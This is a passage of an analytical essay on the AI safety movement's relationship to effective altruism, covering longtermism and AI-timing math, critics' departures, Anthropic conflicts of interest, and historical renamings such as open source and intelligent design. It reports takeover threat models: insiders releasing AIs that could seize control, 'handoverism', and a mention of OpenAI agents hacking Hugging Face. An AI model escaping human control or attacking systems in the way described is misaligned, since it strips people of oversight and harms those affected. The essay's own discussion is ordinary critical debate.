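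Thorstad's second objection is aimed at longtermists. In *High risk, low reward*, he supposes that every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, then the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r. The value of the cut is therefore:

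(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life at any starting level, whether the risk falls from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1. A fixed cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth less to people who think the risk is high. It is worth half a century if the risk is 0.2 percent per century, but only a two-hundredth of a century if the risk is 20 percent, because humanity would then probably die out soon anyway.

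Longtermists can escape this result if the danger is temporary, so that a humanity that survives the next few centuries will be safe for a very long time. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and thinks the evidence for it is poor. His critics think he is too pessimistic about the long run. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) responds to a related paper and describes the argument at issue as starting from a future that might hold 10^52 people. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that the long-run risk could be far below 0.1 percent a year, perhaps 0.01 percent. Humanity could expect to last about 1,000 years at 0.1 percent and 10,000 at 0.01 percent. If both rates are equally likely, the average is 5,500 years, so even a moderate chance of a safe future greatly increases how much is at stake.

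This makes little difference to arguments based on the lives of people alive today. Cutting existential risk by 0.1 percentage points still saves 340,000 American lives on average, whatever happens in later centuries. Thorstad allows that reducing existential risk may be valuable without being astronomically valuable, which is enough for these arguments. If he is right, defenders of AI safety have a good reason to leave longtermism out of their case.

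### Whether people alive today should want AI sooner

Leaving out future generations can also strengthen the case for speeding up AI, which many safety advocates won't like. Everyone alive today is going to die, and advanced AI might be able to prevent that. In 2022, MacAskill warned Alexander that people who heard how important AI was, but weren't longtermists, might accept a small risk of extinction for what AI could do for them, and try to speed it up.

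Suppose that AI, if it went well, would end all death. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. A year's delay would therefore cause about as many deaths as adding 0.75 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and someone who cares only about people now alive should accept the delay only if it cuts the risk by roughly that much. The figure is lower when the risk is high, about 0.6 points at a 20 percent risk, because some of those who die waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

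The best delay then depends on how fast safety improves. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the first year of waiting removes 2 percentage points, which is more than enough to justify the delay. The tenth year removes just under 0.8 points, which is still enough, but the eleventh removes about 0.7, which is slightly too little. So people alive today should want to wait ten years, by which time the risk is about 7 percent. But if the risk starts at 5 percent, the first year removes only half a point, and they should want AI immediately.

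Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works through this trade-off in much more detail. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Without it, he assumes people have 40 more years to live on average. With it, medicine could keep everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years. Launching immediately gives people a longer expected life than never launching if the risk of extinction, x, satisfies:

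(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure is less alarming than it looks, because it compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while safety improves. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is a little over nine years, but if it starts at 20 percent, the best delay is about eight months.

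Eight months is much less than the ten years in the simpler calculation, and nearly all of the difference comes from the death rate Bostrom assumes. He uses a constant 2.5 percent a year, so that people live 40 more years on average. The actual rate is about 0.75 percent, because the world's population is fairly young and most deaths come late in life. Putting that rate into his formula gives a delay of about eleven years. This is somewhat too long, since people become more likely to die as they age, but the answer is still years rather than months.

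Bostrom also argues that people lose more by waiting if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, and that they should be more cautious if they value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. He adds that researchers may learn much more about safety once they have the finished system to test. His practical conclusion is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly toward the capability and then be ready to pause before using it fully. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and lists many ways that a pause could backfire, such as moving the work to less scrupulous countries.

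He also says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than other people, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. But in *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who gives his age as 58, calls speeding up AI in present circumstances "abhorrent". He is worried that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

Binder (2021) reached a similar result five years earlier in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people who wanted to survive would have reason to accept even more risk. Better safety techniques might then not make the world safer, because they could persuade such people to launch AGI earlier.

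The main objection to Bostrom is that hardly anyone cares only about people now alive. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic imagined everybody becoming infertile but otherwise living out happy lives. The critic was confident that practically any politician would call this a catastrophe, but on the view Bostrom examines, it would be no great loss. The critic also said that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality.

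Another commenter replied that people's behavior shows little concern for the distant future, since birth rates are falling and politicians argue almost entirely about the living. Bostrom said that he doesn't endorse the view as a whole and was studying one part of a more complicated morality. He also thought that "benefit currently existing citizens" is a better description of what governments do than "benefit all possible future people." He is probably right, but those aren't the only choices, since most people care about their grandchildren, including the ones who haven't been born yet.

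The four-step argument counts people who will be born soon, which makes a large difference to the timing. If the next 8 billion people to be born have the same weight as the 8 billion now alive, extinction counts as twice as large a loss. A year's delay still means about 60 million deaths, so it has to cut the risk by only about 0.38 percentage points instead of 0.75. Waiting would now be worthwhile if the risk were 5 percent and fell by a tenth each year. Ordinary concern for the next generation or two of descendants is enough to produce this result, without counting people millions of years from now.

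The dispute is also about delaying AI rather than safety research. Work that lowers the risk without slowing AI down is good for people alive today, however impatient they are. The present-generation argument therefore strongly supports a bigger research budget, but its support for a campaign like PauseAI's is less certain. An elderly supporter of a pause has to believe that the risk is high, that waiting will reduce it quickly, or that other people's survival matters more than their own chance of a cure.

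### Whether the case needs EA's way of comparing causes

People can accept EA's method of comparing problems without accepting longtermism, and vice versa. Nanda, for example, wasn't a longtermist in 2022 but still called himself an effective altruist in 2025.

A government doesn't need that method to fund AI safety. Under cost-benefit analysis, it should pay for every program whose benefits exceed its costs, so safer roads and safer AI can both qualify without anyone deciding which is the world's most pressing problem. Effective altruists and government economists both multiply probabilities by outcomes, but US agencies have had to apply cost-benefit analysis to major regulations since the Reagan administration, more than two decades before EA began.

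A donor with a fixed sum or a student with one career has to ask whether AI safety does more good than the alternatives, not just whether it is worth its cost. Alexander calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which charities of the kind GiveWell recommends could save for about $30 million. For the US government, the same chance would save 340 American lives on average, worth $3.4 billion at $10 million each. The government would therefore do well to fund a program that costs $1 billion for each one-in-a-million chance. But a donor who cares equally about everyone now alive, and about nobody else, could save over 30 times as many lives by giving the money to the charities.

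Alexander thinks that good work on existential risk costs much less than $30 million for each one-in-a-million reduction. If so, AI safety beats malaria nets even for a donor who isn't a longtermist, but nobody has measured the cost. A longtermist needs this measurement less, because the lives of future generations could easily make up for a higher cost. So longtermism matters more to the claim that AI safety is the best cause than to the claim that it is a good one. A commenter raised a similar objection to Nanda, who had conceded that a reasonable person could accept his argument and still think that climate change, global poverty or factory farming was a bigger problem. Nanda replied that most of these disagreements are about facts. Another commenter thought that some people who already work on other important, neglected problems should continue.

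Nanda saw one real drawback in teaching people about AI risk without the method of comparing causes that led EA to it. He thought that if early EA had recruited people only to fight global poverty, it might never have taken up other causes. Similarly, a movement that recruits people only to work on AI and pandemics could miss the next big problem. He accepted this drawback for introductory material but wanted people to learn how to compare causes later.

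Most safety organizations lose little if they stop comparing causes. An institute that studies AI systems doesn't have to keep checking whether another problem has become more urgent, just as a cancer charity doesn't have to keep checking whether malaria has. The comparison matters more for large funders and career advisers, who decide where to send the next thousand people and would need to notice if AI safety stopped being the best choice.

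## People who left over disagreements about AI companies and ethics

Some people reject EA because they think it is wrong about something important, and would do so even if the name were popular. Holly Elmore of PauseAI objects to how the movement's core treats everyone else, including campaigners. Connor Williams, who writes about AI, thinks EA is too close to AI companies to lead the opposition to them. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thinks the ethics of many effective altruists could lead them to risk human extinction.

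These objections are about beliefs and allegiances, so they offer a standard for judging whether a break from EA is substantive. An organization that says it has separated from EA should be able to name a similar change in its own beliefs or allegiances. However, only Elmore clearly left. Hendrycks was already complaining about the Bay Area community as a PhD student and may never have considered himself a member, while Williams is arguing about who should lead.

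### Elmore on lending EA your name

In an EA Forum post, Elmore says she wanted "effective altruist" to mean anyone who works out the best way to improve the world and then does it, but that she lost that fight. By her account, the Centre for Effective Altruism decided around 2017 to focus on producing "core EAs", and the movement began steering people into a few careers. For a while, she says, insiders treated even donating money as outdated.

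Her argument for leaving goes roughly like this:

1. A small core decides what EA is, because it writes the introductory materials, controls the money and sets the trends.
2. Anyone who takes part and uses the name lends support to what the core does, and shares responsibility for it.
3. Ordinary members can't change this from inside. Elmore had a lot of influence and spent a long time trying.
4. People can keep the friends, the conversations and the ideas without the label.
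5. So people who object to what the core does should leave.

Her evidence for the first premise is partly personal. She used to work at Rethink Priorities, a research organization, and says that Open Philanthropy dictated what such think tanks studied and whether they could share it. She also says the pressure to please the funder made it harder for her to think clearly. This is one former employee's account, and Luke Muehlhauser's remark that Open Philanthropy's grantees often contradict one another suggests otherwise, although a funder can tolerate disagreement and still choose the questions.

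Elmore admits that the fourth premise is weakest on money. She says that taking a grant creates a bond, and that people who can't accept responsibility for that bond perhaps shouldn't take the grant. Not taking one was easier for PauseAI than it would be for most groups, since Open Philanthropy had already turned it down. She thinks effective altruists prefer desk work and elite connections to public campaigning. Technical researchers often need jobs or cooperation from AI companies, whereas PauseAI wants to stop those companies from building their most powerful systems.

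Most people who replied reject the second premise. One forum user, who admires the effective altruists working on global development, asked what leaving would even involve. They use the label because they want to find the best way to help others, and suspected they had never been as involved as Elmore. Masley (2026), in *3 thoughts on effective altruist comms*, says that promoting EA's ideas shouldn't mean endorsing any person or organization associated with it. Masley can talk at length about markets or the philosopher Quine without endorsing everyone who likes them.

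That answer is good for somebody who only writes about the ideas, but less good for a university group organizer who uses the core's reading list and grants to send students into the careers it recommends. Elmore also complains that effective altruists act as a group when there are benefits to share but as individuals when there is blame. She and Alix Pham, who asked sympathizers to acknowledge their EA ties, agree that respectable names improve the movement's standing. Pham therefore wants people to lend their names, while Elmore withdrew hers because she no longer thought EA deserved it.

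### Shares in AI companies

Williams argued in the online magazine AI Frontiers that "humanists" should replace EA in leading the opposition to the AI industry, because EA has become entangled with the companies and too willing to let AI decide the future. The article appeared on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

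Many EA supporters own Anthropic shares. Moskovitz and Tallinn invested early, and the company's founders have reportedly pledged to donate 80 percent of their equity. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) complains that the company now employs new billionaires and multimillionaires who are effective altruists, "hiding in plain sight", or at least curious about the movement.

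A promise to give the money away doesn't remove the conflict of interest, and may make it harder to notice. Suppose a donor intends to give $1 billion of Anthropic stock to global health charities, and Congress is considering a safety law that would cut the share price by 20 percent. The law would cost the charities $200 million. At about $4,300 per life, the price implied by Scott Alexander's figures, that money would save roughly 47,000 people. The donor therefore has a respectable moral reason to oppose the law, and might be less likely to suspect his own motives than a selfish shareholder would be.

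The EA Forum commenter who raised the problem in 2025 worried that effective altruists might be too soft on Anthropic, be too hard on OpenAI, or slant policy proposals in Anthropic's favor. The commenter also worried that researchers might avoid criticizing Anthropic because a future funder could own part of it, even if that funder wouldn't mind. The commenter added that nobody should treat EA as a credible source on cryptocurrency or on Asana, Moskovitz's software company, either. But EA doesn't specialize in advising governments about those, whereas AI policy is central to its work.

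Some of the ties involve governance rather than money. In 2025 Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which in theory can exercise significant control over the company. A critic on the forum described a loop in which EA sends people to AI companies, they become wealthy, and their donations help pay for the organizations that evaluate those companies.

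The forum commenter suggested a firewall between donors who hold Anthropic stock and the staff who choose grants. That could stop a donor from punishing a critic, but outsiders would have to trust that it was enforced. Selling the shares and spreading the money across other industries would address the financial conflict more directly, although the conflicts from friendships and marriages would remain.

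The main reply to Williams is that effective altruists are also among Anthropic's harshest critics. An Anthropic employee who identifies with EA said in 2025 that much of the strongest opposition to the company was associated with the movement. A long critique on the EA Forum accused Anthropic's leaders of breaking or quietly weakening safety commitments. Such criticism counts against the idea that effective altruists speak for the company, but it does much less to settle the conflict of interest, because forum members can criticize Anthropic freely while the largest donors fund other things.

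### Handing control to AI

In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) also objects that handoverism is mainstream in EA. Williams defines handoverism as the belief that humanity should give control to an all-powerful AI, which would then decide the direction of our species, and cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports it.

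Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), so her impression depends heavily on whom she had met. Her opening example is also ambiguous. An employee of a large AI company told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no other option once superintelligence existed. He most feared that everyone would die. He expected a handover and preferred it to extinction, but did not necessarily want one.

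Another problem with using the estimate as evidence against EA is that it covers the AI safety community, which includes many people who have never been involved in EA. Williams also accepts that other influential ideologies in AI are friendly to a handover. Showing that the view is mainstream in EA would require asking effective altruists a question that separates what they want from what they expect.

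In late November 2026, Amodei denied that he or Anthropic supported a handover. Williams finds the denial hard to believe because of Amodei's own writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, looked for contradictions and found that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to an exception was a slide from a 2023 company presentation, which Mowshowitz doubted had gone through full corporate approval. He also noted that much of the criticism of Amodei on this subject came from OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic.

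But Mowshowitz gives Williams's side a better argument than the one about Amodei's sincerity. He believes most AI companies know people don't want a handover but have no better plan. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not building superintelligent AI. A company could therefore sincerely oppose a handover and still cause one. On that view, the important question for an effective altruist at Anthropic is what would keep humans in charge, which "I don't want AI to rule us" doesn't answer.

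### Hendrycks on utilitarians at AI companies

In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Hendrycks criticizes total utilitarianism, the theory that people should maximize the sum of well-being across all sentient beings. The theory gives no special weight to humans. If AI systems can feel pleasure and produce more of it "per watt" than people, the theory implies that resources should go to them rather than to people. Philosophers use the term "utility monster" for a being that turns resources into pleasure this efficiently, and have long used the idea as an objection to the theory.

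Hendrycks says that many influential employees of AI companies are utilitarians or lean that way, and that humanity may face a choice between guaranteed survival and a chance of enormous well-being for AIs. He imagines the public voting to keep AI under human control. Utilitarians inside a company might see this as locking in a terrible mistake and release AIs that could take over. He acknowledges that perhaps none of the employees he names endorse extinction, but he argues that some utilitarians might think it a risk worth taking.

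Suppose a future under permanent human control is worth 1 unit of well-being and a future full of blissful AIs is worth 1,000. If releasing the AIs has a 1 percent chance of producing the bliss and otherwise destroys everything, releasing them has an expected value of 10 units. A strict total utilitarian should therefore release them, even though the most likely result is that everybody dies for nothing.

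Small changes to the example reverse the answer. If the AIs are as likely to suffer terribly as to flourish, the expected value of releasing them is zero, and the utilitarian should keep humans in control. If another century of research would raise the chance of bliss from 1 percent to 90 percent, waiting raises the expected value from 10 units to about 900. Forum critics of the essay made similar points, saying that AI systems might have no well-being or might mostly suffer, and that an AI with the wrong goals wouldn't maximize anybody's happiness. So a total utilitarian usually has strong reasons for caution. Hendrycks's scenario is most worrying when the limits on AI are permanent, because then there is nothing to wait for.

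Hendrycks has some evidence that people think along these lines. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute sometimes distinguished human extinction from existential risk. Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", so it does not necessarily include a future in which AIs replace us and flourish. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Hendrycks also cites a paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman that describes a compromise in which AIs get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get the rest. He calls the human share a terrarium, which is a little unfair, since 0.01 percent of a galaxy with 100 billion stars is 10 million stars.

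The evidence about AI companies is much thinner. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, estimates that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, but this is one person's estimate and covers the whole profession rather than effective altruists. For Anthropic, Hendrycks relies mostly on who shared a house and who married whom. Those ties show that the people know one another well, but not what anyone would do if the public voted to limit AI. At least one person who worked on AI safety at Anthropic, Neel Nanda, was very skeptical of utilitarianism while there.

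Hendrycks proposes that once AI can do more of the research itself, the US government should block the influence of "utilitarian insider threats" in AI companies. He also wants AIs to follow something closer to commonsense morality, such as Eigenism, the theory that you should care about others in proportion to how closely connected you are to them. A forum critic replied that, by the theory's own figures, the family dog matters about three-quarters as much as all strangers from other cultures combined.

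Not all effective altruists rejected the essay. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* called it "excellent" and well informed, and said effective altruists needed to be ready to answer it. Its writer had recently complained about unfair stereotypes of the movement, and later added that they disagreed with the essay's conclusions.

The two AI Frontiers essays are less independent than they look, because the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, launched the magazine in 2025. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that the center also led the MisAnthropic Statement, a public warning about Anthropic's risk-taking that came out the day before the company's shares went on sale and now has more than 1,000 signatories. Hendrycks has advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which competes with Anthropic. EA money helped build the center, which received several million dollars from Open Philanthropy in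 2022 and 2023 and now publishes some of EA's strongest critics.

### Working inside the companies

Effective altruists who work at AI companies usually defend this as a way to reduce harm. Holden Karnofsky, who is now at Anthropic, argues that too many of its competitors don't believe in the risks and would be delighted if it slowed down, because they could recruit more easily and would be more likely to win. He thinks a careful company at the frontier can develop cheap safety measures that others might copy. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar case in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), saying that the company wanted a "race to the top" on safety. Karnofsky and the spokesperson both have an obvious interest in this argument being right.

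Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, agrees that competition is the problem but draws a different conclusion. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, because falling behind is too damaging. Benton mentions that hundreds of OpenAI agents had recently hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and thinks Anthropic has avoided anything as severe partly through luck. Benton decided to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates the safety of AI systems.

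The two sides disagree about whether a careful company influences its competitors more than they influence it. If competitors copy its safety measures, an extra researcher inside the company can improve the whole industry. If the company has to match their speed to survive, that researcher may mostly be helping it go faster. Jacob Coxon, another former Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Nolan reports that more than 100 people attended to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human involvement.

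Benton and Coxon broke with a company, but their resignations don't show whether they also broke with EA. Joe Carlsmith instead left EA's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, after almost seven years there. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He still thought the existential risks were substantial, supported restraint in building more capable AI, and acknowledged that owning Anthropic stock might distort his incentives. He kept the beliefs that had taken him to Open Philanthropy, so by Elmore's standard he hadn't left EA.

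## How earlier movements changed their names

Before AI safety, people in several other fields dropped an awkward name and carried on with much the same work. The American Eugenics Society did this in 1972, creationists in the late 1980s, and some free software programmers in 1998. AI researchers also did it when the name "artificial intelligence" put off funders. How much else changed varied widely, and comparing these cases helps distinguish a cosmetic rebranding from a substantive break.

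### From free software to open source

Richard Stallman, a programmer, began campaigning for free software in 1983. By "free" he meant that users may run a program, study and change it, and pass on copies, whatever they paid for it. To change a program, people need its source code, the instructions that programmers write and read. His GNU project wrote much of a free operating system and released it under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets people modify a program but requires them to pass on the same freedoms with any version they distribute. Stallman thought software without these freedoms was a social wrong, not just an inferior product.

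The new name followed a business decision. On 22 January 1998 Netscape, whose web browser was losing ground to Microsoft's, announced that it would give the browser away and publish the source code of the next version. According to the press release, which Baker (2008) reprinted in the blog post *Anyone remember this?*, the browser on its own had brought in about 45 percent of Netscape's revenue at the end of 1996 and only about 13 percent a year later. Netscape hoped that outside programmers would improve the browser and that more users would mean more customers for its other products. It promised a license "building on the heritage" of the GPL, but did not present users' freedom as a matter of principle. Netscape (1998) released the code on 31 March.

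Eric Raymond, a programmer who had written an influential essay on how volunteers built the Linux operating system, flew to California to help Netscape. In *The Revenge of the Hackers*, Raymond (1999) recalls that the company's chief executive had called his work a "fundamental inspiration" for the decision. He feared that if Netscape failed, businesses would ignore programmers like him for another decade.

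Christine Peterson came up with the term "open source software" in early February 1998. She ran the Foresight Institute, a think tank concerned with nanotechnology and AI, where a group had been meeting since late 1997 to discuss computer security. In *How I coined the term 'open source'*, Peterson (2018) says the group wanted to promote free software, but newcomers kept assuming that "free" referred to the price. Somebody then had to explain that it referred to freedom, which sidetracked the conversation. A friend in public relations told Peterson that "open" was overused, and she agreed, but she had no better name.

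At a strategy meeting that week Peterson said little, because she wasn't a programmer and doubted that the others would take a proposal from her seriously. Her ally Todd Anderson, a programmer, used the phrase while talking about something else. A few minutes later another participant used it too, apparently without noticing. By the end of the meeting Raymond had endorsed it. Only about a tenth of Peterson's notes concern the name, since the main topic was which companies to approach. She dates the meeting to 5 February, while Raymond and the official history by the Open Source Initiative (2006) date it to 3 February.

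Peterson and Raymond also disagree about why the old name had to be replaced. Peterson says the only problem was clarity, and that nobody at the Foresight meetings raised a political objection. Raymond says most of the damage was political, because corporate managers associated "free software" with communism and hostility to intellectual property. He concedes that this was unfair to Stallman's Free Software Foundation, but says its real position "didn't matter" once managers believed the stereotype. Both accounts could be accurate, since Peterson was describing the discussions in which the idea arose and Raymond was describing the campaign that followed.

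Raymond called that campaign marketing and "re-branding". He thought programmers had tried for years to persuade their bosses with technical arguments and failed, so he wanted to go straight to the chief executives of the Fortune 500 and the newspapers they read. In late February he and Bruce Perens, a leading member of the project that produces the Debian version of Linux, founded the Open Source Initiative to explain and protect the name.

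On 7 April some of the best-known programmers in the field met in Palo Alto and voted to adopt the label "open source". Raymond wrote in *Open Source Summit* that this committed them to persuading companies with "economic, self-interested, non-ideological reasons". He lists about a dozen participants, including Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, but not Stallman. The organizers had announced the meeting as a "Freeware Summit". According to the Foresight Institute's *1998*, a later retelling, Sara Winge of the publisher O'Reilly went to the hotel desk and had the sign changed.

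Stallman (1998) had already answered both arguments for the new name on 16 February, in *It's Still Free Software*. He admitted that "free software" was ambiguous, with two natural meanings of which one was right, but he thought "open source" was worse because its only natural meaning, that you can see the code, was wrong. A company can publish its code and still forbid people to change or share it.

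He also objected that the new name left out the ethics. He agreed that talk of freedom made some people uneasy, and that keeping quiet about it had attracted users, especially businesses. But he argued that people who chose free software because it worked well would have no reason to refuse a proprietary program that worked better. Only people who valued freedom for its own sake would refuse, and people would not learn to value it from a campaign that never mentioned it.

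A year later, one of the founders came to partly agree with this view. Perens (1999), in *It's Time to Talk about Free Software Again*, still held that the two names were "just two words for the same thing". But he thought the new one had played down the freedoms and unfairly overshadowed the Free Software Foundation, and he feared the Open Source Initiative was drifting from its original values. He described the new name as a first stage that had got the world's attention, and teaching people about freedom as the second. He also resigned from the initiative's board. Salon's *Name that movement* (1999) reported that his resignation shocked people who followed the subject, since Perens had registered "open source" as a trademark.

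### What the new name changed

Raymond was now addressing executives and investors instead of engineers, so the campaign's arguments shifted from users' freedom to reliability, lower cost and better features. The campaign then gained new corporate allies in Corel, which announced a Linux-based computer in May 1998, and the database companies Oracle and Informix, which committed themselves to Linux in July. Raymond regards the July commitments as the end of the campaign's most vulnerable period.

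It is hard to say how much of this the new name caused. Netscape made its decision for commercial reasons before anyone had proposed "open source", and Linux was also improving quickly. Peterson strongly believes that the name helped the idea spread through business, and she may be right. But she and Raymond both had a stake in the name's success, and we can't observe what would have happened if everyone had kept the old one.

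The code and most of the licenses stayed the same. Perens had written the first draft of Debian's rules for which software counted as free, and Debian adopted them in 1997. The new organization produced the Open Source Definition by revising these rules and removing the references to Debian. A program released under the GPL in January 1998 counted as open source in March without any change to its license.

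In a later essay, *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, Stallman accepts that the two terms cover almost the same programs. As far as he knows, all free software whose source code has been released would qualify as open source, but a few open source programs are not free software. The license for Open Watcom, for example, doesn't allow people to make a modified version and use it privately. Stallman is more worried about devices that check each program for the manufacturer's digital signature. The owner of such a device can read and change the code but can't usefully run the changed version.

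The two sides differ more over what to do when freedom and quality conflict. If a company sells an excellent program but keeps its code secret, Stallman says, a pure open source enthusiast would be surprised it worked so well and ask for a copy, while a free software activist would reject it and support a project to write a replacement. Some supporters of open source have proposed using open source development to build software that restricts access to films and music. Stallman would consider that software worse if sharing its code made the restrictions more reliable.

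His prediction from 1998 has partly come true. He says that nearly all GNU/Linux distributors now add proprietary programs and invite users to see them as an advantage, and he partly blames open source rhetoric for this. But his original article already complained about a Linux distribution "chock full" of proprietary software when the new name was about two weeks old, so the name can't be the whole cause. He also cites a survey by Lakhani and Wolf, who recruited free software developers through a website that didn't promote the view that software should be free. A considerable fraction were still motivated by that view, so the belief persisted after the name changed, at least among developers.

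In *Essay RFC delayed* (August 1999), Stallman compared the free software and open source movements to political parties competing for support in one community. He disputed Raymond's assumption that the community needed business support above all. People from both movements still worked on the same software.

### From creation to intelligent design

The biology textbook *Of Pandas and People* is a much clearer case of a change in words alone, because its drafts survive. The Foundation for Thought and Ethics, a Christian organization, was preparing the book when the US Supreme Court decided *Edwards v. Aguillard* on 19 June 1987. The court struck down a Louisiana law that required public schools teaching evolution to also teach "creation science", on the ground that the law advanced a religious doctrine. Dean Kenyon, one of the textbook's authors, had given a sworn statement in the case defending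 creation science.

*Of Pandas and People* came out in 1989, according to the National Center for Science Education, which campaigns against creationism in schools. It argued for "intelligent design", the idea that an intelligent agent must have designed living things. In 2004 the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, required schools to tell ninth-grade biology students that evolution had gaps and that the book was available as a reference. Parents sued, and their lawyers obtained the book's drafts from the publisher.

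Barbara Forrest, a philosopher who testified for the parents, compared the versions in her *Supplement to Expert Witness Report* (Forrest, 2005). A 1987 draft defined "creation" as the sudden appearance of different kinds of living things, made by "an intelligent Creator", with fish already having fins and scales and birds already having feathers, beaks and wings. The 1993 edition defined "intelligent design" in the same way and with the same examples, except that "an intelligent agency" replaced the Creator. The chapter titles had barely changed since the first draft in 1983, and a computer comparison found that many passages survived almost word for word.

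Jon Buell, who ran the foundation, said in his deposition that "creation" had been only a "placeholder". Forrest replied that the same drafts used "creation" and "intelligent design" side by side as synonyms. The 1983 draft, for instance, says that creationists regard water as a major example of intelligent design in nature. A reviewer of that draft seems to have treated the word as more than a placeholder, suggesting in the margin that "creationist" be added so that readers would have no doubt which alternative to evolution the authors meant.

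Forrest testified for one side, but Judge John E. Jones III reached the same conclusion in *Kitzmiller v. Dover* in December 2005. He found that the authors had systematically replaced about 150 uses of "creation" and related words soon after the 1987 ruling, with no corresponding change in content. He treated this as strong evidence that intelligent design was creationism under a new label, and ruled against the board. The board's lawyers had argued that "creationism" meant only belief in Genesis, a young earth and Noah's flood. The judge replied that this was one of several forms of creationism. The drafts support him, since their authors described young-earth belief as one of several creationist views.

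### The American Eugenics Society

Eugenicists wanted to improve the human population by influencing who had children. In the 1920s the American Eugenics Society promoted the idea at state fairs, where it ranked families by their mental, physical and moral health. *American Eugenics Society Papers* (2000), the American Philosophical Society's guide to the group's archive, describes an exhibit with lights that blinked rapidly to show how often a "defective" was born and slowly for a "high grade" birth. In 1972 the group changed its name to the Society for the Study of Social Biology, which it announced in its journal the following year.

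By then the word "eugenics" had been an embarrassment for decades. In October 1938 a sister body, the Eugenics Research Association (1938), called a meeting to rename itself the Association for Research in Human Heredity. In London the geneticist Lionel Penrose renamed the *Annals of Eugenics* the *Annals of Human Genetics*. Penrose was a critic of eugenics, so the journal's new name went with a real change of view.

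The American society's work began to change long before its name did. According to the archive guide, the society slowly shifted toward population control, genetics and later medical genetics, starting in the 1930s. It also put less emphasis on heredity and paid more attention to environment. Frederick Osborn, the society's secretary from 1928 to 1972, took much of the credit. The historian Garland Allen, who studied the papers, concluded that Osborn's fundamental views had not changed and that he had done less to moderate American eugenics than he suggested.

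Osborn's writing gives Allen some support. *Christianity and Eugenics*, a history of religion in the British and American eugenics societies, quotes him as saying in 1966 that science had "thoroughly disproved" the idea of Anglo-Saxon superiority. Twelve years earlier he had written a "Eugenics Credo" in which he criticized social scientists for encouraging the belief that all races are "the same". He didn't rank the races in it, but he confidently treated mixture between them as generally harmful.

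The society's funding changed at yet another time, in the early 1950s, when the society moved from New Haven to New York and the Population Council gave it offices and money. The council was itself funded by the Rockefellers, according to the American Philosophical Society's *A Guide to the Genetics Collections at the APS*. Between 1971 and 1973, probably little about the society visibly changed except its name. But its activities and funding were by then very different from those of the 1920s, though Osborn had been there for most of the time in between.

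### Artificial intelligence under other names

AI researchers stopped using their field's name when it became a liability, without ever voting on a new one. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council and judged that it had fallen far short of its promises, and British support for it shrank. When the government put substantial money into the subject again in 1983, through the Alvey program, it used the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

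After the US market for expert systems (programs that followed a specialist's rules) collapsed in the late 1980s, researchers described their work as machine learning, informatics or knowledge-based systems instead of artificial intelligence. The New York Times reported in 2005 that some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because they were afraid people would take them for dreamers.

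Some of these substitutes were accurate descriptions rather than euphemisms. "Machine learning" dates from the 1950s and describes one part of AI more precisely than "AI" does, so somebody who used it in 1990 may have wanted to avoid putting off funders or simply to be accurate. The field's methods also changed in the 1990s, when researchers relied more on statistics and less on hand-written rules because the statistical methods worked better. But when AI became fashionable again in the 2010s, companies and researchers readily took the old name back, which suggests that many of them had avoided it because of its reputation rather than because it was inaccurate.

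### Four tests

These cases suggest four questions to ask about any change of name:

1. Did the content change along with the name?
2. Did different people take control, or did the money come from somewhere else?
3. Did newcomers gain a say in what the group does?
4. Did people who kept the old name split off and argue against the new one?

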